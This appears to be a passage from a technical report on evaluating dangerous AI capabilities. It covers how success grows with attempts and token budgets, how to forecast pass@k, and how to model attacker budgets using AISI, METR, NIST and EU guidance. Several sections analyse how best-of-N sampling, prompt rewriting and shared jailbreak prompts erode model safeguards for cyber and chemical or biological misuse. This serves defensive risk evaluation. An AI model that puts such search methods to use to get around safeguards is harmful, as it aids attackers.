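A task that the model solves 10% of the time would fail the two-success rule 92% of the time, although an attacker with 50 attempts would almost certainly solve it. Such tasks are common. On tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even rarer successes can be real. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) collected 10,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems and found that correct answers to many of them were rare but did occur.

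The rule also becomes weaker as the search grows. In 1,000 attempts at an impossible task, a judge that accepts 0.1% of failures has a 26% chance of accepting at least two. The rule would have to require five successes to keep the chance of a false result below 1%.

An evaluator can avoid much of this trade-off by running more attempts after a single success. Suppose a model succeeds at a task once in five attempts, and the evaluator runs 40 more. If the model's true success rate is 10%, there is a 92% chance that at least two of the new attempts will succeed. If the task is impossible and the judge has an independent 0.1% chance of accepting each failure, the chance of at least two false successes is less than 0.1%.

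## How does success grow with the search budget?

A searcher with a larger budget can make more attempts, let each attempt run longer, let the model submit several answers within an attempt, or rewrite the prompt after each failure. A capability curve plots the success rate against the search budget, measured in attempts, tokens or dollars. An evaluator who stops while the curve is still rising will underestimate what a searcher with a larger budget could get from the model.

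### Seven benchmarks at larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line work), SWE-Bench Pro (software repair), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), HealthBench (medical questions), and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions from many academic disciplines). The researchers also reused results from two of the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, bringing the total to 12 models. Each model made five attempts at each task in each version of the experiment.

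All attempts on the five main benchmarks used one simple scaffold, with 5 to 30 million tokens allowed per attempt. When an attempt grew too long for the model to read at once, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary. An attempt counted as a success from the model's first correct submission onward, so the curve shows the share of attempts that had succeeded by each token count.

The table compares each benchmark's usual budget with the largest one tested. For the two software benchmarks, it uses the upper end of the usual range. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget, assuming success rises linearly with the logarithm of the budget.

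| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | about 9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | about 1 point |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | about 12 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | about 6 points |
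| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | about 0.1 points |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising budgets beyond the usual levels would improve scores little on either software benchmark. But the gain on TerminalBench was small mainly because the budget increased by only 37%. TerminalBench's curve was rising almost as steeply as FrontierMath's.

Their test for flattening supports this. They compared success at the largest budget with success at half that budget, and called a curve flat if it was gaining less than one point per tenfold increase in budget. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench, as were all ten models tested on the institute's 71 capture-the-flag challenges. On HealthBench, every model's curve had flattened within the usual 16,000 tokens. Results on the other benchmarks varied by model. On FrontierMath, for example, the curves of the two oldest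 models flattened early, while later models generally kept improving.

The AI Security Institute reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The choice of starting point also explains why this figure is larger, since most of the improvement came before the budget reached the upper end of the usual range.

The FrontierMath gain is less certain than it looks in the table. McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 problems, so one problem is worth more than 8 points, and the gains varied widely between models.

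A flat curve can mean that the model has reached its limit, that it has little left to gain, or that the scaffold keeps it from using more tokens productively. On The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, the curves flattened for the oldest of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seemed unable to get further, and for the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, which had already completed most of the steps. McFadyen and colleagues could not tell whether HealthBench depends on knowledge that extra tokens can't supply, or whether another scaffold or judge would have shown larger gains.

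Readers often can't place a published score on a curve of success against search budget. Of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked for their main benchmarks, 42 did not state a token budget and 34 did not state the number of attempts per task.

### What feedback adds

The model could submit another answer even in the version of the experiment that gave no feedback on whether an answer was right. The table shows how much the success rate rose after the first submission.

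| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 points | 7.5 points |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 points | 12.4 points |
| HealthBench | 12.7 points | 15.7 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 points | 16.0 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points |

Only the differences on SWE-Bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam were statistically significant. Without feedback, 98% of attempts at the exam questions ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. Being told that an answer is wrong gives the model a reason to try a different one. On TerminalBench, feedback mainly reduced the number of submissions needed. Models achieved 90% of their eventual gain within 5 submissions with feedback, compared with 14 without.

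Hackers often get such feedback. But someone who could mark every answer to expert-level academic questions would usually have little need for the model, so most users would gain less than 25.2 points from resubmission.

Even the 9.3 points may be too high for an ordinary user. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was correct, but a user without a verifier might choose the wrong one. When they counted only the first or only the last submission, success rates without feedback fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Success rates did not change on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept their correct answers. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

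### One long attempt or several short ones

A searcher with 10 million tokens could use them all on one attempt or make ten attempts of 1 million each. McFadyen and colleagues compared these options, counting the ten short attempts as solving a task if any of them succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total budget at which ten attempts became better |
|---|---|---|---|
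| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | about 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5 to 10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9 to 10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23 to 30 million tokens |

At smaller budgets, one long attempt did better than several short ones. To repair software, a model may have to read code, make a change, run tests and correct its mistakes, and ten attempts that all stop halfway achieve no more than one. When the model can answer a question in a few thousand tokens, the budget allows many separate attempts.

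Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget into short attempts. On FrontierMath, three of the four newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, even at the largest budget. An evaluator who runs only short attempts could therefore underestimate a new model more than an old one. McFadyen and colleagues did not make this comparison for hacking tasks.

### What newer models do with more tokens

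A newer model's curve can rise higher because it solves tasks that older models couldn't, because it solves the same tasks more often, or because it needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, reliability and efficiency. They measured all three on the five main benchmarks and the capture-the-flag challenges.

Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks. On the capture-the-flag challenges, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, the extra tasks they solved were mostly hard. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four, including the capture-the-flag challenges, but did not clearly change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

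The added tasks tend to be hard, and hard tasks tend to need more tokens, so a test with a small fixed budget can miss much of what a new model has gained. These trends hold on average, but the AI Security Institute says newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

### Hacking tasks

Until late 2025, larger budgets rarely changed the results of the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, because most models got stuck early. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute's March 2026 report on work with the testing company Irregular, found that newer models could use 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allowed. Models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. That would be about six tasks in the full suite of 71.

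Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. For example, the institute says a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling, so the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens. A single attempt still cost only about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. An evaluator's expense comes from repeating such attempts on many tasks.

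A curve for single attempts doesn't show what several attempts could achieve. In the institute's example, 25 attempts of 2 million tokens each would use as many tokens as one attempt of 50 million. Together, the 25 attempts could solve anywhere from 5% to 72% of the tasks, depending on how much the model's chance of success varies between tasks.

Irregular also suggests plotting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high when attempts are too short to succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when most of the extra tokens go to attempts that are already stuck. The cost on difficult tasks followed this pattern in the tests by Irregular and the institute.

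A larger budget also raises estimates of how long a task a model can complete. The AI Security Institute measures this with a time horizon like METR's, but at 80% success instead of 50%. For the leading models, it estimates a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Across models released over the past year, the estimated horizon also grew about 60% faster with the larger budget.

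The 14-hour figure is doubtful, because the longest task in the suite takes an expert only 12 hours. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that only six tasks take eight hours or more, and that without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, the latest models succeeded too often for the institute to calculate a horizon. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks every time within the cap. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time within the cap, and the sixth every time once the institute removed it. The evidence that larger budgets extend the horizon is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the 14-hour figure.

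Tasks that take people longer also generally require more tokens. The AI Security Institute found this pattern, with large variation, when it compared the successful attempts that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. A fixed token cap therefore tends to cut off attempts at the longest tasks first. One recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress on rebuilding software, a job that would have taken an engineer weeks.

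### Simulated networks

The Last Ones is a 32-step cyber attack test that runs from exploring a corporate network to copying data from a protected database. It comes from *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a 2026 study by Folkerts and colleagues. McFadyen and colleagues, who reused the test, cite that study as evidence that differences between leading models often become clearer at high budgets.

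No model had completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, but smaller budgets can still provide useful evidence if an evaluator counts the steps completed. Partial progress can be an early sign of a later jump in the success rate, because a small improvement at each step has a large effect on a long chain. If a model completed each of 32 steps independently with a probability of 90%, it would finish the attack 3% of the time. At 98% per step, it would finish 52% of the time.

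In tests the AI Security Institute reported in May 2026, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts each are too few to show that one model is better. Attempts could use up to 100 million tokens, and the institute expected performance to keep improving beyond that, especially for recent models. GPT-6.2 Astra later succeeded in all 12 attempts at a harder network, so a larger budget could not raise the success rate on that test, though a smaller one might lower it.

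### An attacker's search on a small budget

Wei and colleagues asked what an attacker could gain with eight hours on one high-end AI chip. They tested Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and tried five ways of using the time: making more attempts, allowing longer attempts, rewriting the prompt after each failure, training the model on its own successes, and having the model redesign its scaffold.

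The reported relative improvement of more than 40% over a 58% baseline means a success rate above 81%, or more than 29 of the 36 test tasks on average. The baseline allows one attempt per task, but the improved figure allows repeated attempts, so it applies only to targets that the attacker can reset.

Rewriting the prompt gave the largest gain, ahead of the plain repetition that pass@k measures. It needed only one extra model call per attempt, in which the model read the failed attempt and suggested a change. Redesigning the scaffold and training were harder on such a small budget because both required practice tasks and many trial runs.

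The 40% is itself the best score from a search. Wei and colleagues picked each method's best result using the same 36 tasks they reported it on, so luck may account for part of the gain. The tasks came from a high school competition, and the model is now old. The experiment is better evidence that a small search can help than of how much it would help with a current model.

Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators increase the number and length of attempts until success stops rising, and that they show it has stopped. This can be very expensive when each attempt needs tens of millions of tokens, so researchers have tried to predict success at larger budgets from smaller tests.

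### Predicting success after more attempts

Using the average success rate across tasks in the pass@k formula tends to overestimate success, because tasks differ in difficulty. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) also warns about this error.

A common remedy is to assume that the tasks' success rates follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. A small α means that many tasks have success rates close to zero. Averaging (1 − p)^N, the chance that N attempts at a task all fail, over the Beta distribution gives, for large N:

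success after N attempts ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α)

Here C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the share of unsolved tasks by 10^(−α). If α is 0.3, the share roughly halves each time, so a model that leaves 40% of tasks unsolved after 100 attempts would leave about 20% after 1,000 and 10% after 10,000.

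The evaluator estimates α and β by finding the values that make the observed success counts most likely. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) combines this method with a rule for distributing attempts unevenly among the tasks. It reports predictions at least as good as those of the other methods it compared, at every number of attempts tested.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested the Beta model on how often repeated attempts led a model to answer 159 harmful requests. This kind of success reflects the model's safeguards more than its skill. From 100 attempts at each request, they predicted the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts, for 12 combinations of attack, model and judge.

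Their preferred method started from the measured share of failures after 100 attempts and used α only to predict how that share would decline with more attempts. Its average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for putting each request's observed success rate directly into 1 − (1 − p)^N. The 1.66 figure is from the abstract and agrees with the detailed results, but the introduction gives 1.25.

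This is a good result for a tenfold extrapolation, but an evaluator of dangerous capabilities would face a harder problem. In ten of the 12 combinations, the true figure was about 88% or higher, which left little room for the forecast to be much too low and even less for it to be too high. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, one of them by 6 points. The forecasts also predicted the judge's marks, including any false successes. For one combination of attack and model, the two judges' totals after 1,000 attempts were 98% and 88%. A forecast that closely matches either total doesn't show which judge was right.

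Feng and colleagues also found that one attack was less successful than another on a single attempt but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. Their formula implies that risk grows slowly with extra attempts when α is small, because many requests then almost never succeed. They say instead that a small α makes risk grow rapidly.

### Predicting the best of many prompts

The Beta model predicts the results of repeated attempts at a set of tasks. For a search over prompts, the question is instead how effective the best prompt will be when someone tries many more of them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, using prompts that asked for dangerous chemical or biological information.

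Each prompt has some probability of producing the harmful output, even if that output doesn't appear in a small test. Jones and colleagues extrapolated from how quickly the probabilities rose among the ten prompts where they were highest. They assumed that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by a constant factor. For example, suppose the highest probability is typically 10^−6 among 100 prompts and 10^−4 among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the highest probability will be about 0.2% among 10,000 prompts and 1.7% among 100,000.

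Of the misuse forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts of the highest probability were that close, but the average miss, on a logarithmic scale, was about a factor of 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

The winner's curse had little effect on these inputs because, in most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of a specified harmful output directly from the model instead of estimating it from a few attempts. An evaluator with only success counts might mistake a lucky prompt for an effective one and extrapolate from the inflated figure. However, the specified output was only a stand-in for useful help.

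The method also requires later prompts to come from the same source as the tested ones, so the forecaster needs access to the distribution of prompts after release, as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes. Jones and colleagues considered only attackers who don't adapt. An attacker who studies which prompts come closest to working could find better ones much faster than someone drawing more prompts at random.

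### When extrapolation fails

A small test may not distinguish two models that would perform very differently in a long search. Suppose an evaluator makes two attempts at each task. One model succeeds 20% of the time on half the tasks and never on the others. Another succeeds 5% of the time on four-fifths of the tasks and 30% of the time on the rest. For both models, the evaluator should expect two successes on 2% of tasks, one success on 16% and none on 82%. Yet after 50 attempts at each task, the first model would solve 50% of the tasks and the second 94%.

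The evaluator would need more attempts at each task. Adding more tasks wouldn't help, because the expected results are identical. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that, in general, results from n attempts per task determine pass@k up to k = n but usually leave a range of possible values for larger k. Predicting a single value in that range requires an assumption about how the tasks' success rates are distributed.

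A success rate measured at a small budget can be consistent with a very wide range of rates at a larger one. Suppose a model solves 60% of tasks within 50 attempts. Ignoring random error, a simple bound from Singh and Singh implies only that it would solve between 60% and more than 99.9% within 500. It would stay at 60% if the remaining tasks are impossible for the model, and exceed 99.9% if all tasks are equally hard.

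Using all the success counts narrows the range. Singh and Singh tested this on four sets of results from *Large Language Monkeys*, which collected 10,000 answers to each problem. They calculated what an evaluator with only 16 attempts per problem could conclude about 1,000 attempts. The table gives their results as success rates.

| Model and problems | Possible success at 1,000 attempts | Success implied by 10,000 answers |
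|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, competition mathematics | 83% to 99.9% | 93% |
| Llama-3-70B, competition mathematics | 92% to over 99.9% | 97% |
| Llama-3-70B, school mathematics | 99.5% to 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Llama-3-70B, competitive programming | 22% to 50% | 29% |

Singh and Singh emphasise the remaining failure rate. Its highest possible value was between 1.5 and over 2,600 times its lowest. The ratio was largest for the 70B model on competition mathematics, where nearly every problem gets solved even at the highest possible failure rate. It was smallest for competitive programming, but the possible success rate there ranged from 22% to 50%. An evaluator concerned with misuse would care more about that range, because it could determine whether a model crosses a threshold.

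With 64 attempts per problem, all four ranges became narrow. But the calculation assumed an unlimited supply of similar problems, and a real test with 100 tasks would also have random error.

Singh and Singh then fitted the Beta model to the results expected from 64 attempts. On school mathematics, it predicted a success rate of 99.999% instead of about 99.8%, a small difference even though it underestimated the remaining failure rate by a factor of more than 85. On competitive programming, it predicted about 28%, while their best estimate was 32%. The second error is more serious in a misuse test because it makes the model look less capable. The Beta model also underestimated success on competition mathematics, by one or two percentage points.

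A curve fitted to repeated attempts can't predict what happens when the attacker changes the method. A forecast for 1,000 attempts with one prompt doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the prompt after each failure, and a forecast for attempts of 2 million tokens doesn't cover attempts of 100 million tokens. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* fits repeated attempts at six token budgets together, which partly combines the growth from more attempts with the growth from longer ones. But its budgets range only from 128 to 4,096 tokens, far fewer than hacking tasks require.

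Predicting success in longer attempts is especially hard when the shorter ones never succeed, as on The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. In such cases, the number of steps completed would be a better basis for prediction, but a model can get permanently stuck at one step. The AI Security Institute lists how to predict success from runs with smaller budgets as an open question and is developing methods to do so. Until those methods work, an evaluator can test a forecast by fitting it to results from smaller budgets, predicting the result at the largest budget available, and comparing the prediction with an actual run at that budget.

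## Whose search budget should the evaluator assume?

A capability curve gives a success rate for every search budget, so anyone who uses one to judge the risk of misuse has to decide how much an attacker could spend. The search in the running example tried 50 configurations on each of 100 tasks, for a total of 5,000 attempts. At $10 an attempt, it would cost $50,000, a small sum for a government but more than most individuals could pay.

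### The cost of a first success

If each attempt costs c dollars and succeeds independently with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, so the expected cost of the first success is c/p. At $10 per attempt and a 1% success rate, that is $1,000.

Costs vary widely around this average. Half of the attackers in this position would succeed after spending about $690 or less, but one in 20 would need about $3,000 or more. An attacker with $1,000 can afford 100 attempts, which gives a 63% chance of success. The table shows the chance for other budgets at the same price per attempt.

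| Budget | Attempts at $10 each | Success if p is 1% | Success if p is 0.1% | Success if p is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| $1,000 | 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| $10,000 | 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |
| $1 million | 100,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The AI Security Institute reported an average cost of about $10 per attempt on hacking tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens. Irregular, its partner in that work, allowed 1,000 turns per attempt. Irregular's average costs ranged from under $1 for easier challenges to $20 for medium and most hard ones, and approached $100 for a few of the hardest. At $100 per attempt and a 1% success rate, a first success would cost $10,000 on average.

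Other attacks are far cheaper. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes LLMVD.js, a system that looks for security flaws in packages of reusable JavaScript code and writes exploits to confirm them. It spent an average of $0.089 per package, and $0.084 on the packages it exploited. The paper gives the second figure as the average cost per valid exploit, but that figure excludes the packages on which the system failed, which an attacker also has to pay for. Each exploited package would cost about $0.18 if the system exploited one package in two, and about $9 if it exploited one in 100.

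An attacker who doesn't care which target they hit can use the average success rate as p in c/p. Suppose the model always breaks into a tenth of targets and never into the rest. At $10 an attempt, that attacker pays $100 per success on average. Someone who wants to break into one particular company will either succeed on the first $10 attempt or never succeed, and the average success rate doesn't show which.

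### When an attack is worth the cost

A criminal will also compare the cost with the value of a success and the risk of getting caught. Let V be the value of a success, q the chance that an attempt gets the attacker caught, and L what they would then lose. An attempt is profitable on average if:

p × V > c + q × L

Suppose a success is worth $50,000, each attempt costs $10 in computing, and 1% of attempts succeed. Each attempt then brings in $500 on average. If each attempt also carries a 0.5% chance of an arrest that the attacker would pay $100,000 to avoid, the expected loss from arrest is $500 per attempt, which is 50 times the computing cost and enough to make the attack unprofitable.

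*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that failures hardly constrain attackers who want the largest total profit from many victims, because attacks on a massive scale can be profitable even if few attempts succeed. This is right when a failed attempt costs only computing. More attempts also spread fixed costs, such as building a scaffold, over more victims, but they don't reduce q × L, which the attacker faces on every attempt. The argument is therefore stronger for criminals who have little fear of arrest than for those whose failures leave evidence that could identify them.

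A success may have no meaningful price for a terrorist group or an intelligence service. The inequality is then of little use, so the evaluator has to estimate the most the group could spend.

### Turning other resources into attempts

Money limits the number of attempts, but an attacker may reach another limit first. Someone who has D days and can run s attempts at once, each lasting h hours, can make 24 × D × s/h attempts. A defender may end the attack sooner, and in laboratory work the attacker may run out of materials. The attacker can make only as many attempts as the smallest of these limits allows. The hypothetical attackers below all pay $10 per attempt, and each attempt lasts five hours.

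| Attacker | Attempts the money allows | Tightest limit | Usable attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with $200 who can't check results | 20 | No verifier | 1 |
| Criminal with $10,000 and a private copy of the target | 1,000 | Money | 1,000 |
| The same criminal on a live network, where 5% of failures end the attack | 1,000 | Detection | about 20 |
| State group with $1 million, 180 days and room for 50 attempts at once | 100,000 | Time | about 43,000 |

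The criminal has the same money in both cases, but the live network cuts the usable attempts by a factor of about 50. An evaluator who considered only the criminal's money would assume far too large a search against that network.

Skill instead raises the attacker's capability curve at every budget, because a skilled attacker gets more out of each attempt. If a better scaffold raises the success rate from 1% to 5%, the expected cost of a success falls from $1,000 to $200, the same as if attempts were 80% cheaper. But if an unskilled attacker's success rate is zero, no amount of money will make up for the missing skill. Practice targets also raise the curve, because they help an attacker choose a better configuration before trying it on the real target.

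Even a fixed amount of computing doesn't determine k. Wei and colleagues calculated that eight hours on one high-end chip would allow up to 33 attempts with 20 rounds of interaction with the practice system each, but only 5 with 50 rounds each. Training the model on its own successes took 7.1 of the eight hours, including collecting the successful runs and testing the result. After training the model or redesigning its scaffold, the attacker would have time left for at most three more attempts. The same budget can therefore give a k of 33, 5 or 3, and the evaluator has to find out which use of it works best.

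### Hosted models and open weights

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, use it without supervision and keep it indefinitely. Someone who uses a hosted model needs an account, and the provider can limit the rate of requests, refuse them or close the account.

If each attempt has a probability b of getting the account closed, and a new account costs A dollars, then an attempt priced at c dollars effectively costs c + b × A. With a 5% chance of closure and a price of $200 for a new account, a $10 attempt effectively costs $20. At a 1% success rate, a first success then costs $2,000 on average instead of $1,000.

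If the provider closes an attacker's account and the attacker can't get another, the effect is the same as a lockout by the target, even if the target allows unlimited tries. This safeguard works only if the provider can recognise the misuse, which is difficult when security researchers send very similar requests.

In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a draft from January 2025, NIST suggests that developers find the lowest level of access at which a red team (people who play the part of attackers) can achieve its goal. The access an attacker might have ranges from limited use of a hosted model to possession of its parameters. If the red team needs the parameters, the relevant attackers are those who could download or steal them.

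The open-weight budget can be relevant to a hosted model because the model could be stolen. METR lists stolen models and models that a company's own employees could modify among the cases where an evaluator should consider further training by an attacker.

### Many small searches

An evaluator who correctly estimates a typical attacker's budget can still underestimate the risk if there are many attackers. Suppose an attempt at a harmful task succeeds once in 10,000 times, and each attacker gives up after spending $200 on 20 attempts. A single attacker has a 0.2% chance of success. If 1,000 people try independently, there is an 86% chance that at least one succeeds. Together they spend $200,000, though none would spend that much alone.

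If all attempts are independent and have the same probability p of success, N attackers making k attempts each are together as likely to succeed at least once as one attacker making N × k attempts. This likelihood is the relevant quantity when a single success would be a catastrophe. For more common crimes such as fraud, the expected number of successes, N × k × p, is usually more useful, and in this example it is two. Extra attackers make no difference if the model can't do the task at all.

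NIST tells developers to consider how many malicious actors may exist. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the European Union's code of practice, lists "the potential number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors to misuse the model" among the possible sources of risk. Multiplying N by k is a simple way to account for the number of actors in a test.

Attackers who share their discoveries are more dangerous than the same number working separately. Suppose one of the 1,000 people finds a prompt that raises the success rate from 0.01% to 5% and posts it online. The expected cost of a success falls from $100,000 to $200 for everyone who uses the prompt, and the others don't have to pay for the search that found it.

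Sharing also helps attackers overcome the winner's curse. A prompt may have worked for one person by luck, but when others try it on their own targets, they in effect run a held-out test. They are likely to keep sharing the prompts that still work and drop the rest.

The evaluator therefore has to consider two budgets. The combined budget of everyone who shares results determines how good a configuration they are likely to find, while each person's own budget determines how many times they can use it. An evaluator could simulate this by searching widely for a configuration, then measuring its pass@k on fresh tasks, with k set to the number of attempts one attacker could make.

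The provider of a hosted model may be able to block a prompt once it becomes public, but nobody can do this for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### Can a red team stand in for the attackers?

A developer can't reproduce every attacker's search, but it may be able to hire a red team that would search at least as well. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, calls this "human-bounding elicitation". The red team's result serves as an upper limit on what the unknown attackers could achieve. The limit's validity depends on the red team being more capable than the attackers, which the essay assesses by comparing their labour and skills.

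The essay gives the example of a red team with 100 full-time contractors. They would outnumber all the lone-wolf terrorists likely to exist, and each contractor would probably be more skilled than each terrorist. If the contractors can't get the model to do something dangerous, the terrorists probably can't either. The comparison is with all the attackers together, so it also accounts for the risk that one of many small searches succeeds.

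The comparison gives a probable limit, because any search depends partly on luck. Suppose that all the searchers are equally skilled and that the quality of each one's best method is an independent draw from the same distribution. With 100 contractors and 10 terrorists, the chance that a terrorist finds the best method is 10/110, or about 9%. With 100 of each, it is 50%. The red team therefore needs to be considerably larger or more skilled than the attackers.

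The red team may also lack an attacker's resources, time, infrastructure or specialised expertise. NIST acknowledges that organisations may be unable to simulate these, and that a realistic simulation could itself be dangerous or unethical. It suggests compensating by making the red team's job easier, for example by giving it more access to the model or dividing a complex task into parts. This helps if the attacker's advantage is time, but less if it is knowledge that nobody on the red team has.

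Redwood Research applies the argument only to what it calls stationary deployments, in which the model and its environment stay the same. But scaffolds and training methods may improve greatly after release. With an open-weight model, the whole machine-learning research community can look for improvements, and a developer probably can't assemble a red team to match it.

The essay proposes that developers forecast these improvements and repeat their tests as conditions change. When researchers publish a better scaffold, the red team can use it just as a terrorist can, so the red team remains competitive with lone attackers even though it could never have invented everything the community did. But repeated testing gives full protection only while the model stays secure on the developer's servers, where the developer can restrict access after discovering a new danger. Once the developer has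 released the weights, it can only warn people.

### What official and evaluator guidance asks

The European code of practice comes close to requiring such a stand-in. Under Appendix 3.2, developers who sign the code must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". They must also use state-of-the-art techniques that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation", such as adjusting computing power, rate limits, scaffolds and tools, or training the model further.

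These requirements can call for different amounts of effort. State-of-the-art elicitation goes well beyond what a novice attacker could do, but matching a foreign intelligence service may be harder still. Because both requirements are minimums, a developer can't justify a weak test by saying that the likely attackers are weak.

Appendix 3.4 of the code requires "adequate compute budgets" that allow for long runs, parallel runs and repetitions, and gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most tests. The code doesn't specify a number of attempts or dollars for these requirements. An attacker may have months or years. Parallel runs can make up for some of that extra time, but they can't replace new ideas that people have in the meantime.

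The code does quantify one type of attacker, but for the purpose of protecting models from theft. Its glossary describes non-state groups comparable to about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on one operation. At $10 an attempt, that would pay for roughly 100,000 attempts. A similar profile for misuse would give evaluators a definite budget to test against.

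The code is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law, which the Commission could enforce from August 2, 2026.

METR's 2024 guidelines, which tell evaluators to "use the highest-performing version" of a model or scaffold, are more specific about technique. METR expects evaluators to make a moderate effort rather than carry out an attacker's whole search, then sort the remaining failures by how easily someone else could fix them. The evaluator can fix a spurious failure, such as a formatting bug, and run the task again, or count the attempt as a success. If the model reasoned badly about a difficult technical concept and the evaluator found no remedy, the attempt still counts as a failure.

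This method allows for attackers with more skill or patience than the evaluator, but not fully for attackers who make more attempts. A model that reasons badly 99 times in 100 will usually fail when an evaluator tests it, yet an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. The evaluator therefore still has to choose k, the number of attempts to assume.

METR also asks evaluators to declare that they don't expect another team to improve the score significantly, and suggests checking this later by having another team try. Such a check would test the argument that the evaluators' search can stand in for an attacker's. If a second team with a similar budget easily beats the first team's score, attackers with that budget might too.

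In its draft, NIST tells developers to "maximize model performance on evaluation tasks". If a threat actor could apply different resources, developers should also "account for that gap when interpreting evaluation results". An evaluator who can run only 10 attempts per task but is worried about an attacker who can run 1,000 would have to extrapolate or leave a margin. NIST also notes that a criminal organisation and a nation state might use the same capability in different ways, so each needs its own threat profile. It would make sense to give each profile its own search budget too. The guidance may still change. Digital Policy Alert's tracking page, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, lists the end of the public consultation in March 2025 as the latest event.

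Evaluators may have less money than the attackers they're concerned about. NAAIMES notes that outside evaluators often have limited resources, and calls it an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice.

Developers' published choices of k are hard to match to any attacker's budget. OpenAI reported pass@12 for GPT-5. If each of the 12 attempts cost $10, the average the AI Security Institute paid, this would represent an attacker with $120 to spend on each target. That might suit a casual user but would be far too little for an organised group. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic reported flexible token limits in its hacking tests. Flexible limits avoid cutting off long attempts, but readers would still need to know how much the attempts cost and who could afford them.

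### Why the assumed budget goes out of date

If each attempt costs c dollars, an attacker with B dollars can afford B/c attempts, so the number of attempts rises as the price falls. The table shows the effect for an attacker with $1,000 and a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, if the price halves every year.

| Time since the test | Cost of an attempt | Attempts for $1,000 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
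| None | $10.00 | 100 | 9.5% |
| 1 year | $5.00 | 200 | 18% |
| 2 years | $2.50 | 400 | 33% |
| 3 years | $1.25 | 800 | 55% |

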